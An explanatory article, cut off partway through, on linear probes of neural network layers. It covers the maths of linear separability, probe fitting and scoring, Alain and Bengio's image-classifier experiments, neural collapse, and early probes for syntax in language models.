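# Linear probes of neural network layers: from image classifiers to space, time and truth in language models

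## Linear separability and how a linear probe measures it

A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to the internal numbers of a trained neural network. It tests whether a weighted sum of the numbers in one layer is enough to recover some property of the input, such as the part of speech of a word, the latitude of a city or the truth of a sentence. Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, a study of image classifiers. Researchers have since applied it to language models and used the results to argue that these models represent grammar, game boards, places, dates and truth.

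### Layers, tokens and activations

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights learned in training, usually applies a non-linear function, and passes on a new list. The list a layer computes for a given input is called an activation. It is a vector, so one can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension per entry.

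Language models work on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of them are transformers, an architecture that keeps a vector for each token position. Each layer adds its output to that vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. The Bau Lab, which teaches a course on the internals of neural networks, credits Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) with introducing the idea in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In Meta's Llama-2 models, which Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, the vectors have 4,096 entries in the smallest model and 8,192 in the largest.

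### Four points that no line divides

Two classes of points are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide them. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. A linear classifier defines a flat boundary by computing a weighted sum of a point's coordinates and picking a class according to whether the sum exceeds a threshold.

Even four points can be arranged so that no line separates their classes. Put (0, 0) and (1, 1) in class A, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in class B. This is the XOR pattern, short for "exclusive or", because class B holds the points where exactly one coordinate is 1. If a line separated the classes, some function s(x, y) = ax + by + c would be negative on both points of class A and positive on both points of class B. But s(0, 0) + s(1, 1) and s(0, 1) + s(1, 0) both equal a + b + 2c, which cannot be both negative and positive, so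 no such line exists. More generally, Jena, Ramani and Rasheed (2025) show in university lecture notes that no linear function can give one label to two opposite corners of a convex quadrilateral and the other label to the remaining two.

Now add a third coordinate, z, equal to the product of the first two.

| Point (x, y) | z = xy | x + y − 2z | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | A |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | A |
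| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | B |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | B |

The plane x + y − 2z = ½ separates the classes perfectly. The product z adds no new information, since it is computed from x and y, but it allows a weighted sum to separate the classes. The non-linear steps inside a network can have the same effect, so a property that no hyperplane separates in the raw input may be linearly separable several layers in. A linear probe measures how linearly separable the property is at a given layer.

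### Fitting a probe

The procedure has five steps.

1. Freeze the model, so that nothing about the probe can feed back into its weights.
2. Run labelled inputs through the model and record the activation at one layer. For the name of a city, Gurnee and Tegmark save the residual stream at the last token of the name. With n inputs and d dimensions this gives a table of n rows and d columns.
3. Fit the probe to some of the rows.
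4. Score it on the rows that the fit left out.
5. Repeat with a fresh probe at every layer, and compare the scores.

In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) writes the original model as f, its representation of an input x at layer l as fₗ(x), and the probe as a function g that maps fₗ(x) to a property z. The probe's score depends on the model, the probe and the data used for each, so a low score can come from any of these.

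Researchers mostly use one of three fits. Logistic regression is the usual choice for yes-or-no properties. For an activation h it gives the probability

p(h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ),

and the fit chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log(the probability given to the correct label). With more than two classes a softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities that sum to 1, takes the place of σ. The problem is convex, as Alain and Bengio note, so the fit cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best one.

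For numerical properties, such as latitude or a year, researchers use ridge regression. Let A be the table of activations and Y the table of target values. The fitted weights are

Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY.

The first term is the squared error, and the second penalizes large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit noise in the training data. Gurnee and Tegmark set λ by leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each candidate value by predicting every training example with a probe fitted to all the others.

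The difference-in-means direction needs no optimisation at all. It is the vector from the average activation of one class to the average activation of the other:

θ = μ₊ − μ₋.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) define a mass-mean probe as p(h) = σ(θᵀh), where θ is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes. For new data from the same distribution as the training data, they use a corrected form, p(h) = σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each one's class mean. The corrected form is linear discriminant analysis, which Ronald Fisher published in 1936.

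Marks and Tegmark use this crude method because logistic regression can return a different direction from the one along which the model stores the property. For example, suppose a model stores truth by adding (1, 0) for a true statement and (−1, 0) for a false one, and stores an unrelated feature by adding −2, 0 or 2 times (1, 1). The true statements then lie at (−1, −2), (1, 0) and (3, 2), and the false ones at (−3, −2), (−1, 0) and (1, 2).

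The difference in means is (2, 0), which is exactly the direction of truth. It classifies poorly because the unrelated feature also moves points along the first coordinate, so a threshold at zero misclassifies two of the six. The difference x − y cancels the unrelated feature and equals 1 on every true statement and −1 on every false one. On separable data, logistic regression converges to the boundary with the widest margin, which here is x − y = 0. If the points have a little noise in every direction, the covariance correction tilts the mass-mean probe to nearly the same boundary.

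So (1, −1) works better for reading truth from the activations, although (2, 0) better describes what the model adds. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) draws the general distinction between a difference vector, which is a displacement within the activation space, and a probe's weights, which are a function on that space. If an invertible matrix A changes the coordinates of the space, the displacement v becomes Av but the weights w become A⁻ᵀw. The two are easy to confuse because a computer stores both as lists of d numbers.

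### Scores and their chance values

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly. Chance accuracy is 50% for two classes of equal size. If 90% of the statements in a dataset are true, a classifier that always answers "true" is 90% accurate, so an accuracy figure means little without the class sizes.

For regressions the usual score is R², the share of the target's variance that the probe predicts:

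R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and guessing the mean every time gives an R² of 0. On held-out data, R² is negative if the predictions are worse than that guess.

AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one, with ties counting half. It depends only on how the scores rank the examples, not on the threshold. In the six-point example, scoring by the first coordinate gives an AUROC of 7/9, or 0.78, though the accuracy at a threshold of zero is only 67%. The chance value is 0.5. An AUROC of 0 means that every negative example scores higher than every positive one, so the probe's direction separates the classes but has the wrong sign.

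Chance is a low baseline, however. Belinkov imagines an experiment that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. Researchers can compare such a score with that of a probe on a randomised copy of the network, and several studies have found that a classifier can decode a good deal even from random features. They can also compare it with the score of a probe on static word embeddings, which are learned from which words occur together and give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Only the margin over such baselines can be evidence of what the model learned.

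### Why the training score proves little

Activation spaces have thousands of dimensions, which makes points in them easy to separate. The information theorist Thomas Cover quantified this in 1965. Suppose p points in N dimensions are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2ᵖ ways to sort the points into two classes. Let C(p, N) be the number of these that a hyperplane through the origin can separate.

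Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the count by adding one point at a time. Each separable labelling of the first p points extends to the new point in at least one way. It extends in both ways if some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings of this kind is C(p, N − 1). Hence

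C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1),

and working this back to a single point gives

C(p, N) = 2 × [ (p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1) ].

The formula can be checked on the four XOR points. The constant term in a boundary adds one dimension, so lines in the plane correspond to N = 3, and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 separable labellings out of 16. The other two are XOR and XOR with its labels swapped. Adding the product as a coordinate raises N to 4, and all 16 labellings become separable.

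When p is no larger than N, the bracket contains every binomial coefficient in its row. These add up to 2ᵖ⁻¹, so C(p, N) = 2ᵖ and every labelling is separable. Some of Marks and Tegmark's true-or-false datasets contain 1,500 statements. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate 1,500 points in general position however they are labelled, even if coin tosses decide the labels. At 8,192 points, twice the number of dimensions, half of all labellings are still separable. Real activations need not be in general position, especially when the sentences come from one template, so the theorem is a reason to distrust high training accuracy but doesn't predict what that accuracy will be. Regression has the same weakness, because without the ridge penalty a probe can match any list of target numbers exactly if there are no more examples than dimensions and the activations are linearly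 independent.

Testing a probe on held-out examples shows whether it has overfitted. A probe that has fitted labels set by coin tosses will score about 50% on new examples labelled the same way, even if its training score is perfect. Alain and Bengio warn that a probe that merely overfits gives a meaningless measurement, and Gurnee and Tegmark concede that probes as large as theirs can memorise a lot.

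The choice of held-out examples also matters. If the training and held-out sets both include cities from every country, a latitude probe can score well on the held-out cities by picking up which country each is in. Holding out a whole country is a harder test. Researchers say a probe generalizes when it scores well on data of a different kind from its training data, and much of the dispute over truth probes is about whether they generalize in this sense.

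### Decodable and used

If a probe passes all these tests, the property is decodable, meaning that a probe can predict it from activations on examples outside the training set. This doesn't establish that the model uses the property. Belinkov attributes this limitation to the procedure. Researchers train the model on one task, freeze it, and then train the probe on another, so the probe's score never depends on what the model later does with the activation. The information may be a by-product that the model doesn't use. Or, as Gurnee and Tegmark say of their own probes, the probe may have combined simpler features to predict the property, and the model may use only those features.

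Testing whether an activation affects a model's output takes a causal intervention, in which a researcher changes the activation during the model's run and checks whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark use one form of this, called patching. They give a model the sentence "The city of Toronto is in Canada", in a prompt that asks whether the statement is true, and save its activations. They run the same prompt with "Chicago" in place of "Toronto", swap in one saved activation at a chosen layer and token, and record how far the model's output shifts from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". If a swap shifts the output, something in that activation affects the answer.

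Another form of intervention adds a vector to the activation, and the choice of fit matters here too. In the six-point example, adding (2, 0) to the false statement at (−1, 0) moves it to (1, 0), the true statement with the same value of the unrelated feature. The logistic-regression direction, (1, −1), classifies better, but adding it moves the false statement to (0, −1). That point also counts as true, but the unrelated feature has changed from 0 to −1.

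### The linear representation hypothesis

A weighted sum of a network's activations may not recover anything interesting. The usual reason to expect that it will is the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models encode features as directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave the claim its current form. In a linear representation, each feature i has a direction Wᵢ and a strength xᵢ, and the activation is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. In the classic example, from static word embeddings, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Elhage and colleagues argue that linear representations are the natural format for networks because most of a network's computation is linear. They also use small models to demonstrate what they call superposition, in which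 a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly perpendicular, so the features interfere somewhat.

A successful probe is weaker evidence for the linear representation hypothesis than it looks. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims, that a model stores features linearly and that a linear readout can recover them. For example, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites work which found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Seven points on a circle are in convex position, so a straight line can separate any one of them from the other six. A separate linear probe for each day could therefore be perfect even if no single direction captures the order of the week.

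Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features that networks use are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. They count the circle of days as evidence against the strong version. Yao and colleagues would allow a linear feature to occupy a plane instead of a line, in which case the circle is not a counterexample. Hardly any result could refute the weak version, because showing that one feature is not linear does not show that the others are not. Results also depend on the test. GloVe, a set of static word embeddings, reportedly solved 75% of analogies of the king-and-queen type on one benchmark and fewer than 30% on a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined and refutable only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset.

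## 2016 to 2018: Alain and Bengio probe image classifiers

Researchers cite the paper that gave linear probes their name as 2016, 2017 or 2018. Alain and Bengio posted it in October 2016 and last revised it in November 2018, and many researchers cite 2018. Others cite 2017, when it was a poster at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR's *Workshop Poster Sessions* (2017) lists it in the workshop track on the afternoon of 24 April, so it was not a main conference paper.

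Alain and Bengio studied image classifiers, networks that take in pixels and give a probability for each class on a fixed list, such as "ship" or "frog". Training compares only the network's final output with the correct label, so they wanted a way to measure how close each intermediate layer comes to solving the task.

### An earlier measurement with kernels

Montavon, Braun and Müller (2011), in *Kernel Analysis of Deep Networks*, had already measured how a classification problem changes from layer to layer. They extended *Layer-wise analysis of deep networks with Gaussian kernels* (Montavon, Müller and Braun, 2010) to more datasets and larger networks. Bengio was the journal's editor for the 2011 article, and Alain and Bengio cite it.

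Their tool was a kernel, a function that measures how similar two activations are. They used the Gaussian kernel,

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 when the two activations coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The constant σ sets how fast it falls. For n images, the similarities of all pairs fill a table with n rows and n columns. The eigenvectors of this table, sorted from the largest eigenvalue down, are its principal components, and the first d of them give each image d new coordinates. Montavon and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to those d coordinates and recorded its error, e(d). They counted a layer's representation as good if the error was low even for small d.

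This test can reach zero error on classes that are not linearly separable, because the kernel lets the boundary curve. The four XOR points are an example, since no line divides their two classes. If neighbouring corners of the square have similarity a, the eigenvalues of the similarity table are (1 + a)², then 1 − a² twice, then (1 − a)². The first three components amount to a constant and the two original coordinates, so a classifier limited to them still gets a point wrong. The fourth component is positive on one class and negative on the other, so the error reaches zero at d = 4.

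Montavon and colleagues trained their networks on 10,000 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and on 10,000 greyscale photographs of ten kinds of object from CIFAR. In a plain fully connected network, where every unit receives every output of the layer below, each further layer gave a lower error with fewer components. On the digits, most of the separation between classes happened in the plain network's first layers. In a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole image, more of the separation happened in the last layers. On the photographs, the plain network hardly separated the classes until its last layer.

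These networks had only two hidden layers, too few to show much of a trend across depth. Alain and Bengio dropped the kernel, fitted a linear classifier directly to the activations, and used this method on much deeper networks.

### Less information, better classification

Alain and Bengio began from the apparent contradiction that linear classifiers predict the label better from deeper layers, even though those layers cannot contain more information about it than earlier ones.

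The first half of this is a theorem, the data processing inequality. Let Y be the label and H(Y) its entropy, which measures how uncertain it is. For ten equally likely digits the entropy is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The mutual information between the label and an activation is the amount of this uncertainty that knowing the activation removes:

I(Y; h) = H(Y) − H(Y | h).

Suppose each layer computes its activation from the previous layer's alone. The information that two consecutive layers jointly contain about the label can be split up in two ways:

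I(Y; hₖ, hₖ₊₁) = I(Y; hₖ) + I(Y; hₖ₊₁ | hₖ) = I(Y; hₖ₊₁) + I(Y; hₖ | hₖ₊₁).

Once hₖ is known, hₖ₊₁ is known too, so the term I(Y; hₖ₊₁ | hₖ) is zero. The term I(Y; hₖ | hₖ₊₁) cannot be negative. Hence

I(Y; hₖ₊₁) ≤ I(Y; hₖ).

A layer can preserve or lose information about the label but cannot add any, so the pixels contain at least as much of it as any layer above them.

Alain and Bengio answer that classification depends on how easy the information is to use, which mutual information doesn't measure. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's bytes. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person can spot the lion quickly only in the photograph.

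The answer can be made exact by splitting a probe's loss in two. The average cross-entropy of a probe over the whole distribution of inputs is

loss at layer k = H(Y | hₖ) + gapₖ.

Here H(Y | hₖ) is the uncertainty about the class that remains for an observer who sees the activation and has unlimited computing power. The gap is the extra loss that arises because the probe can only take weighted sums. Formally, it is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true class probabilities and the probe's. By the data processing inequality, H(Y | hₖ) never falls with depth. But the gap can fall, and the probe improves if the gap falls by more than H(Y | hₖ) rises.

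On the XOR points, the coordinates determine the class, so H(Y | h) is zero. Logistic regression can do no better than give every point a probability of ½, for a loss of one bit, so the gap between its loss and H(Y | h) is the full bit. Adding the product of the coordinates as a third input lets it bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

A better probe score at a deeper layer means that the layers up to that point did some of the computation that a linear classifier can't do. The information about the image that the probe uses was already in the pixels.

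### Building a probe for a large network

At each layer k, Alain and Bengio fit a separate classifier

fₖ(hₖ) = softmax(Wₖhₖ + bₖ),

where Wₖ has one row of weights for each class. This is the same kind of classifier that sits at the end of the network, so each probe shows how well the network could do if it stopped at that layer and classified from there.

Alain and Bengio wanted to probe the layers while the network was still training. Networks learn by backpropagation, which computes how the loss would change with each weight and passes these gradients backwards from layer to layer. If the probe's gradient reached the network, it would push the layer to become more separable, and the probe would then be measuring its own influence. They therefore blocked the gradient where the probe attaches, and marked the spot in their diagrams with the symbol for a diode, an electrical component that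 lets current through in only one direction.

Alain and Bengio also resisted suggestions to give the probes several layers. Fitting a linear probe is a convex problem, so anyone who does it carefully will get the same loss from the same activations. With multi-layer probes, part of the difference in loss between two layers of the network could come from how well each probe happened to train.

Once a network is trained, researchers can save time by running the images through it once and storing the activations on disk. With ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier, Alain and Bengio could run about 100 images per second through the network but read the saved activations for 6,000 per second from disk.

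Size was the harder problem, because large image classifiers produce a very large number of features (individual entries of an activation) in their early layers. Alain and Bengio attached one probe to Inception v3, a classifier from Google, at a place with 426,320 features. A full probe there would need 426 million weights to cover the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. That is more than ten times as many weights as Inception v3 itself has. A probe that large could also overfit badly.

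Alain and Bengio reduced the number of features in two ways. A convolutional layer produces a stack of channels, each a grid of numbers over the image. For ResNet-50, they pooled each channel's grid into a single number. For Inception v3, they picked 1,000 features at random from each layer and kept the same ones throughout.

Both shortcuts favour some layers over others. ResNet-50 has 256 channels after its first block and 2,048 after its last, so after pooling, the last probe has eight times as many inputs as the first. In Inception v3, 1,000 features are a quarter of a layer with 4,000 but less than one in 400 of the layer with 426,320. Alain and Bengio admit that this gives small layers an unfair advantage and that they found no simple fair solution. They add that 13 of the 17 probes were attached to layers with more than 100,000 features, so most of the comparisons are between layers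 of roughly similar size. Deeper layers of image classifiers tend to have more channels but fewer features in total, so both shortcuts probably favour the deep layers, which is the direction of the result Alain and Bengio report.

### Digits and an untrained network

Alain and Bengio first tested their probes on a small convolutional network for MNIST. Before training, when the network's weights were still random, probe error on test images fell from about 8% on the pixels to about 2% in the later layers.

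An untrained network can do this because of its non-linear steps. A purely linear layer cannot help a linear probe. If the layer computes Ah from h, a probe with weights w on its output computes

w·(Ah) = (Aᵀw)·h,

and a probe on h with weights Aᵀw would have given the same answer. Apart from changes in how much the probe overfits, any gain must come from the non-linear steps. In this network they are max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each small patch, and the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Alain and Bengio found that the first ReLU made the biggest difference. The first convolution also turns 784 pixels into some 25,000 numbers, and by Cover's count of separable labellings, points are easier to separate in more dimensions.

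After training, the error fell at every step except the linear step into the fully connected layer, where no improvement was possible and the error rose slightly.

Probe scores can rise with depth even in a network that has learned nothing, so a rising curve alone is not evidence of learning. MNIST is an extreme case of a dataset that leaves the network little to improve, because a linear classifier on the raw pixels already gets 92% of the digits right. The network has much more to do on ImageNet, where the raw pixels are almost useless to a linear classifier.

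### ResNet-50 and Inception v3

Each block in ResNet-50 adds its output to its input, which raised the question of whether successive blocks gradually refine one representation or replace it with a new one. Alain and Bengio probed a trained ResNet-50 after each of its 16 blocks. On images outside the training set, the probe error was 0.99 at the input, close to the 0.999 expected from random guessing among 1,000 classes. The error fell through the network, apart from one small rise, to 0.31 after the last block.

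The growing number of channels cannot fully explain the falling probe error. That number changes at only three places after the first block, and between those places every probe has the same number of inputs as the one before it. Because the error rises only once in the whole network, it must also fall at nearly all the steps where the number of inputs stays the same. This gradual decline fits steady refinement better than a sudden change, but probe error can't show which occurred, because two layers could encode the classes in completely different directions and still give the same error.

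Alain and Bengio tracked the error of probes on Inception v3 over two weeks of training. At the start, every probe had an error near 100%. By the end, the decrease in error from shallow to deep layers was almost perfectly steady.

Inception v3 also has an auxiliary head, a side branch with its own classifier that leaves the network partway up. The branch's loss contributes to training, and engineers can discard the branch afterwards. Alain and Bengio suspected that this branch was "leading training", meaning that it would have a lower error than the main output early on. They found that it did, but only slightly. This is a small hint that the training loss matters more than depth itself, because the classes were slightly easier to separate in a branch with its own loss than at the end of a longer path.

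### A network with a dead half

In their last experiment, Alain and Bengio used probes as a diagnostic. They built a network for MNIST with 128 fully connected layers of 128 units each, deliberately too deep to train in the ordinary way. They then added a skip connection, a direct path from the start of the network to its middle, which allowed it to train. They expected the network to use its second half first, and wanted to see whether the first half would eventually become useful as well.

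After 2,000 minibatches (the small groups of images used for each training update), the probes still found no useful signal in the bypassed layers, which showed that half of the network was doing nothing for the task. An engineer would not have noticed the problem from the weights in those layers, which were not zero, or from the training loss, which had come down.

In this network, the probe scores improve abruptly in the middle, where the skip connection rejoins. This does not violate the data processing inequality, which assumes that each layer receives only the previous layer's output, because the middle layer also receives a copy of the early signal. A failed probe shows only that a weighted sum cannot recover the digit, so the layer may still contain that information. This makes little difference to an engineer, since a working network should make the digit easier to recover from layer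 to layer.

### Does separability have to rise with depth?

Alain and Bengio concluded that linear separability increases monotonically with depth, never dropping from one layer to the next. They described this as an indirect consequence of training, which requires separability only at the last layer, and called for a deeper investigation into why it happens.

Nothing guarantees that a layer will keep classes linearly separable. If one class sits at −1 and the other at −2, a threshold separates them perfectly, but a ReLU sends both to 0, and after that nothing can separate them. Training discourages such a loss of separability because it would make the network get its labels wrong. That reason applies only when the network has to predict those labels and later layers can't repair the loss.

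#### What happens at the last layer

The pressure on the last layer has a striking result. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers, with three types of architecture on seven datasets. They kept training after the networks had learned to classify practically every training image correctly, which is common practice. As the loss went on falling, four things happened to the activations just before the output, which they call neural collapse:

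1. The activations of each class shrank towards the class mean, so that images of the same class became almost indistinguishable.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equally long and as far apart in angle as possible. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1). For ten classes the angle is a little over 96 degrees.
3. The output layer's weights for each class came to point in the same direction as the class mean.
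4. The network's decision came down to picking the class with the nearest mean.

A linear probe can easily separate the classes in such a layer, and how it is fitted hardly matters. The weights that the network learned by minimising cross-entropy line up with the class means, so logistic regression and difference-in-means give the same direction. The two directions differed in the six-point example of true and false statements because an unrelated feature spread each class out, and neural collapse removes that spread.

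Neural collapse gives only limited support for a steady rise with depth, though. Papyan and colleagues measured only the last layer, and only on training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirms the collapse on training data but reports that it does not occur on test images, for a ResNet18 classifying CIFAR-10 photographs. Neural collapse explains why the classes end up well separated at the output, but their separation could still rise and fall across the earlier layers.

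#### A law for the layers in between

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, studied those layers. They summarise each one by a number D, which they call the separation fuzziness:

D = Tr(SS_w SS_b⁺).

SS_w is the covariance matrix of the activations around their own class means, and SS_b is the covariance matrix of the class means around the overall mean. The sign ⁺ marks a pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix in the directions where it is not zero, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. D is small when the spread within each class is small compared with the distances between classes.

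In trained classifiers, He and Su found that every layer multiplies D by roughly the same factor ρ:

D after l layers ≈ ρˡ × D of the raw input.

For fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, the logarithm of D was almost perfectly linear in the number of layers, with correlations between −0.997 and −1. In one 20-layer network ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers. At that rate, 19 layers would reduce D to about 2% of its value for the raw pixels. The pattern also held in two convolutional networks, AlexNet and VGG, and in residual networks measured block by block.

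He and Su's work looks like the deeper investigation that Alain and Bengio had asked for, since it gives a formula where they had reported only a trend. But He and Su measured D on training data, and the law emerges late in training. In one 20-layer network, it began to appear only after 100 passes through the data. Before training, D may increase with depth.

The two studies also measure different things. In the six-point example, D is 8/3 because the unrelated feature spreads each class out along the line between the class means. A linear layer that replaces (x, y) with (x − y, y) gives all the true statements a first coordinate of 1 and all the false ones −1, so D falls to zero. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly after this layer, but it could also do so before, because a linear layer can't help a linear probe.

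The same thing happens in networks made up entirely of linear layers. *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a closely related measure of fuzziness shrinks by at least a constant factor per layer in such networks. Yet the best possible linear probe cannot improve from one layer to the next.

So a falling D does not imply a better linear probe. D describes how tightly the classes cluster, which matters most for methods that rely on class means. In the six-point example, the linear layer corrects both mistakes of the difference-in-means classifier. Results from untrained networks also suggest this distinction. Alain and Bengio found that random layers helped their probes on MNIST, whereas He and Su found that random layers can make the classes fuzzier. Their networks differed, so the comparison is loose, but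 the two results are compatible if random layers make classes easier to separate without making them cluster more tightly.

The direct evidence for rising linear separability therefore still comes mostly from probes on a handful of image classifiers. It is good evidence for those networks, but the probes all predict the same label as the network.

### Probing for something other than the training target

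Alain and Bengio pointed out that a probe doesn't have to use the network's own labels. One can attach probes throughout a network to find where it contains information about any factor of interest. They did not run that experiment, but a version of it had already been published.

Montavon and colleagues had trained networks to tell whether an image had been flipped upside down, then measured how well each layer's activations served for recognising the digit or object. In the plain fully connected network, the later layers were no better for this than the input. The first layers of the convolutional network were better than the input, and so were those of a fully connected network that had first learned the general statistics of the images without labels. Early layers can thus be useful for predicting a label the network never saw, if the network's design or previous training suits images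 in general.

Neural collapse is an extreme case of this loss of information. Suppose a flip detector collapsed completely, so that every upright image produced one activation at the last layer and every flipped image another. If images of each digit were equally likely to be flipped, the activation would give no information about the digit, and a probe for ten digits would score 10%. The data processing inequality allows a layer to lose any information, and training preserves only what the output needs. Real networks don't collapse completely, especially on new images, but training pushes them in that direction.

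Probe accuracy for a label that isn't the training target should then peak before the last layer, after the network has done the computation that makes the label easy to read and before it has specialised in its own task. Image GPT fits this expectation. Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this transformer in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels* (2020), and trained it to predict an image's pixels one after another, without labels. Linear probes fitted to recognise the object in the picture worked best on features from the middle layers. The last layers have to predict the next pixel, and the object's name is not much help with that.

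Language models show the same pattern on a broader set of tasks. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the activations at each layer of several models as summaries of texts in 32 tasks from a standard benchmark. The models included two transformers, Pythia, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in blanked-out words, as well as Mamba, which has a different architecture. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average, and the best layer was often around the middle.

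Choosing the best of a dozen or more layers after seeing the scores would give it some advantage over the last layer by chance alone. But chance would not put the best layer near the middle so often, and the scores averaged over all 32 tasks were also higher there. A more serious problem is that the tasks include grouping texts by similarity and ranking them, as well as classification. Grouping and ranking depend on distances between activations, so the average doesn't measure only what a linear probe can recover.

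Skean and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of compression. They take a table Z of activations, one row per token, and compute the eigenvalues λᵢ of ZZᵀ. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives shares pᵢ, and the entropy of the shares,

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

measures how many directions the activations spread over. If they all lie along one direction, S is zero. If they spread evenly over r directions, S is log r. In models that predict the next token, S dips sharply in the middle layers, and the same dip occurs in transformers that predict images piece by piece. In BERT the change is milder. Skean and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more here than whether the data are words or pictures.

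The comparison across kinds of data supports that conclusion about compression. It's less clear that compression makes the middle layers useful, since BERT's middle layers also beat its last one, and BERT shows little dip. The simpler part of their explanation, that the last layer can become too specialised in the pretraining task, applies to all three models.

Alain and Bengio's observation is thus better described as a rule about training targets than about depth. When the probe's label is the one the network is trained to output, separability tends to rise all the way to the last layer, because the output layer is itself a linear classifier and training prepares the activations for it. A language model's output layer classifies among possible next tokens, so this reasoning applies to probes for the next token. Language models are not trained to output the latitude of a city, the year of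 an event or the truth of a sentence as such. If a model represents these at all, the layer where they are easiest to read could be at any depth, so researchers fit a new probe at every layer to find it.

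## 2015 to 2021: probes for grammar and the dispute over what they measure

Researchers working on text were fitting linear classifiers to word vectors a year before Alain and Bengio named the method. Belinkov traces the practice to two 2015 papers, one by Arne Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues. Both used static word embeddings to predict properties of a word, such as its part of speech, gender or tense. The aim was to test embeddings in more detail than by checking whether they improved an application.

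Linear probes of a deep network's intermediate layers, which static embeddings lack, arrived in 2016. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) credits three groups with introducing them independently: Alain and Bengio for images, and Ettinger and colleagues and Shi and colleagues for text. Shi's group probed a neural translation system to find out how much syntax it had learned, since it had no built-in grammar, unlike some older translation systems.

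Other groups soon took up the method. Adi and colleagues (2016) probed vectors that each summarise a whole sentence, testing for the sentence's length and the words in it. Hupkes and colleagues worked on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and update a running state. They used probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to test hypotheses about how a network does its task. If the network keeps track of some quantity, a classifier should be able to extract it from the state. Conneau and colleagues (2018) probed sentence vectors for verb tense and the depth of the sentence's parse tree, among other properties.

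Belinkov's survey quotes strong conclusions that these researchers drew from their scores. Conneau and colleagues took a successful probe for tense to mean that the model stores readable information about tense. Adi and colleagues took a failed probe to mean that the model doesn't encode the property, or at least not usefully. Hupkes and colleagues preferred linear probes because a more complex one might infer features that the network doesn't use.

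By 2019 much of this work was about BERT. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) found that properties of single words were easiest to recover from its early layers, then syntax, then meaning in later layers. Older language software handled these tasks in much the same order. *Schrödinger's Tree* (2021) singles out the study in its review of the field.

### The structural probe

Most of these probes predicted one label per word, pair of words or sentence. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a linear transformation of the activations could reveal an entire parse tree. In a dependency tree, an edge links each word except the root to the word that governs it. The distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them.

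The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* uses the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In the sentence's syntax tree, "chef" is one edge from "was", while "store", which comes just before "was", is four edges away, through "to", "went" and "chef". These distances help predict text. Because the chef is out of food, not the store, the next sentence is more likely to be about the chef restocking than about the store being empty.

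The probe consists of a single matrix B, which multiplies every word's activation. The predicted tree distance between words i and j is the squared distance between the transformed vectors:

d(i, j) = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖² = (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀ BᵀB (hᵢ − hⱼ).

Hewitt and Manning fit B by gradient descent on sentences that linguists have parsed by hand. For each sentence, they sum the absolute errors |true distance − d(i, j)| over all pairs of words and divide by the square of the sentence's length, so that long sentences don't dominate the total.

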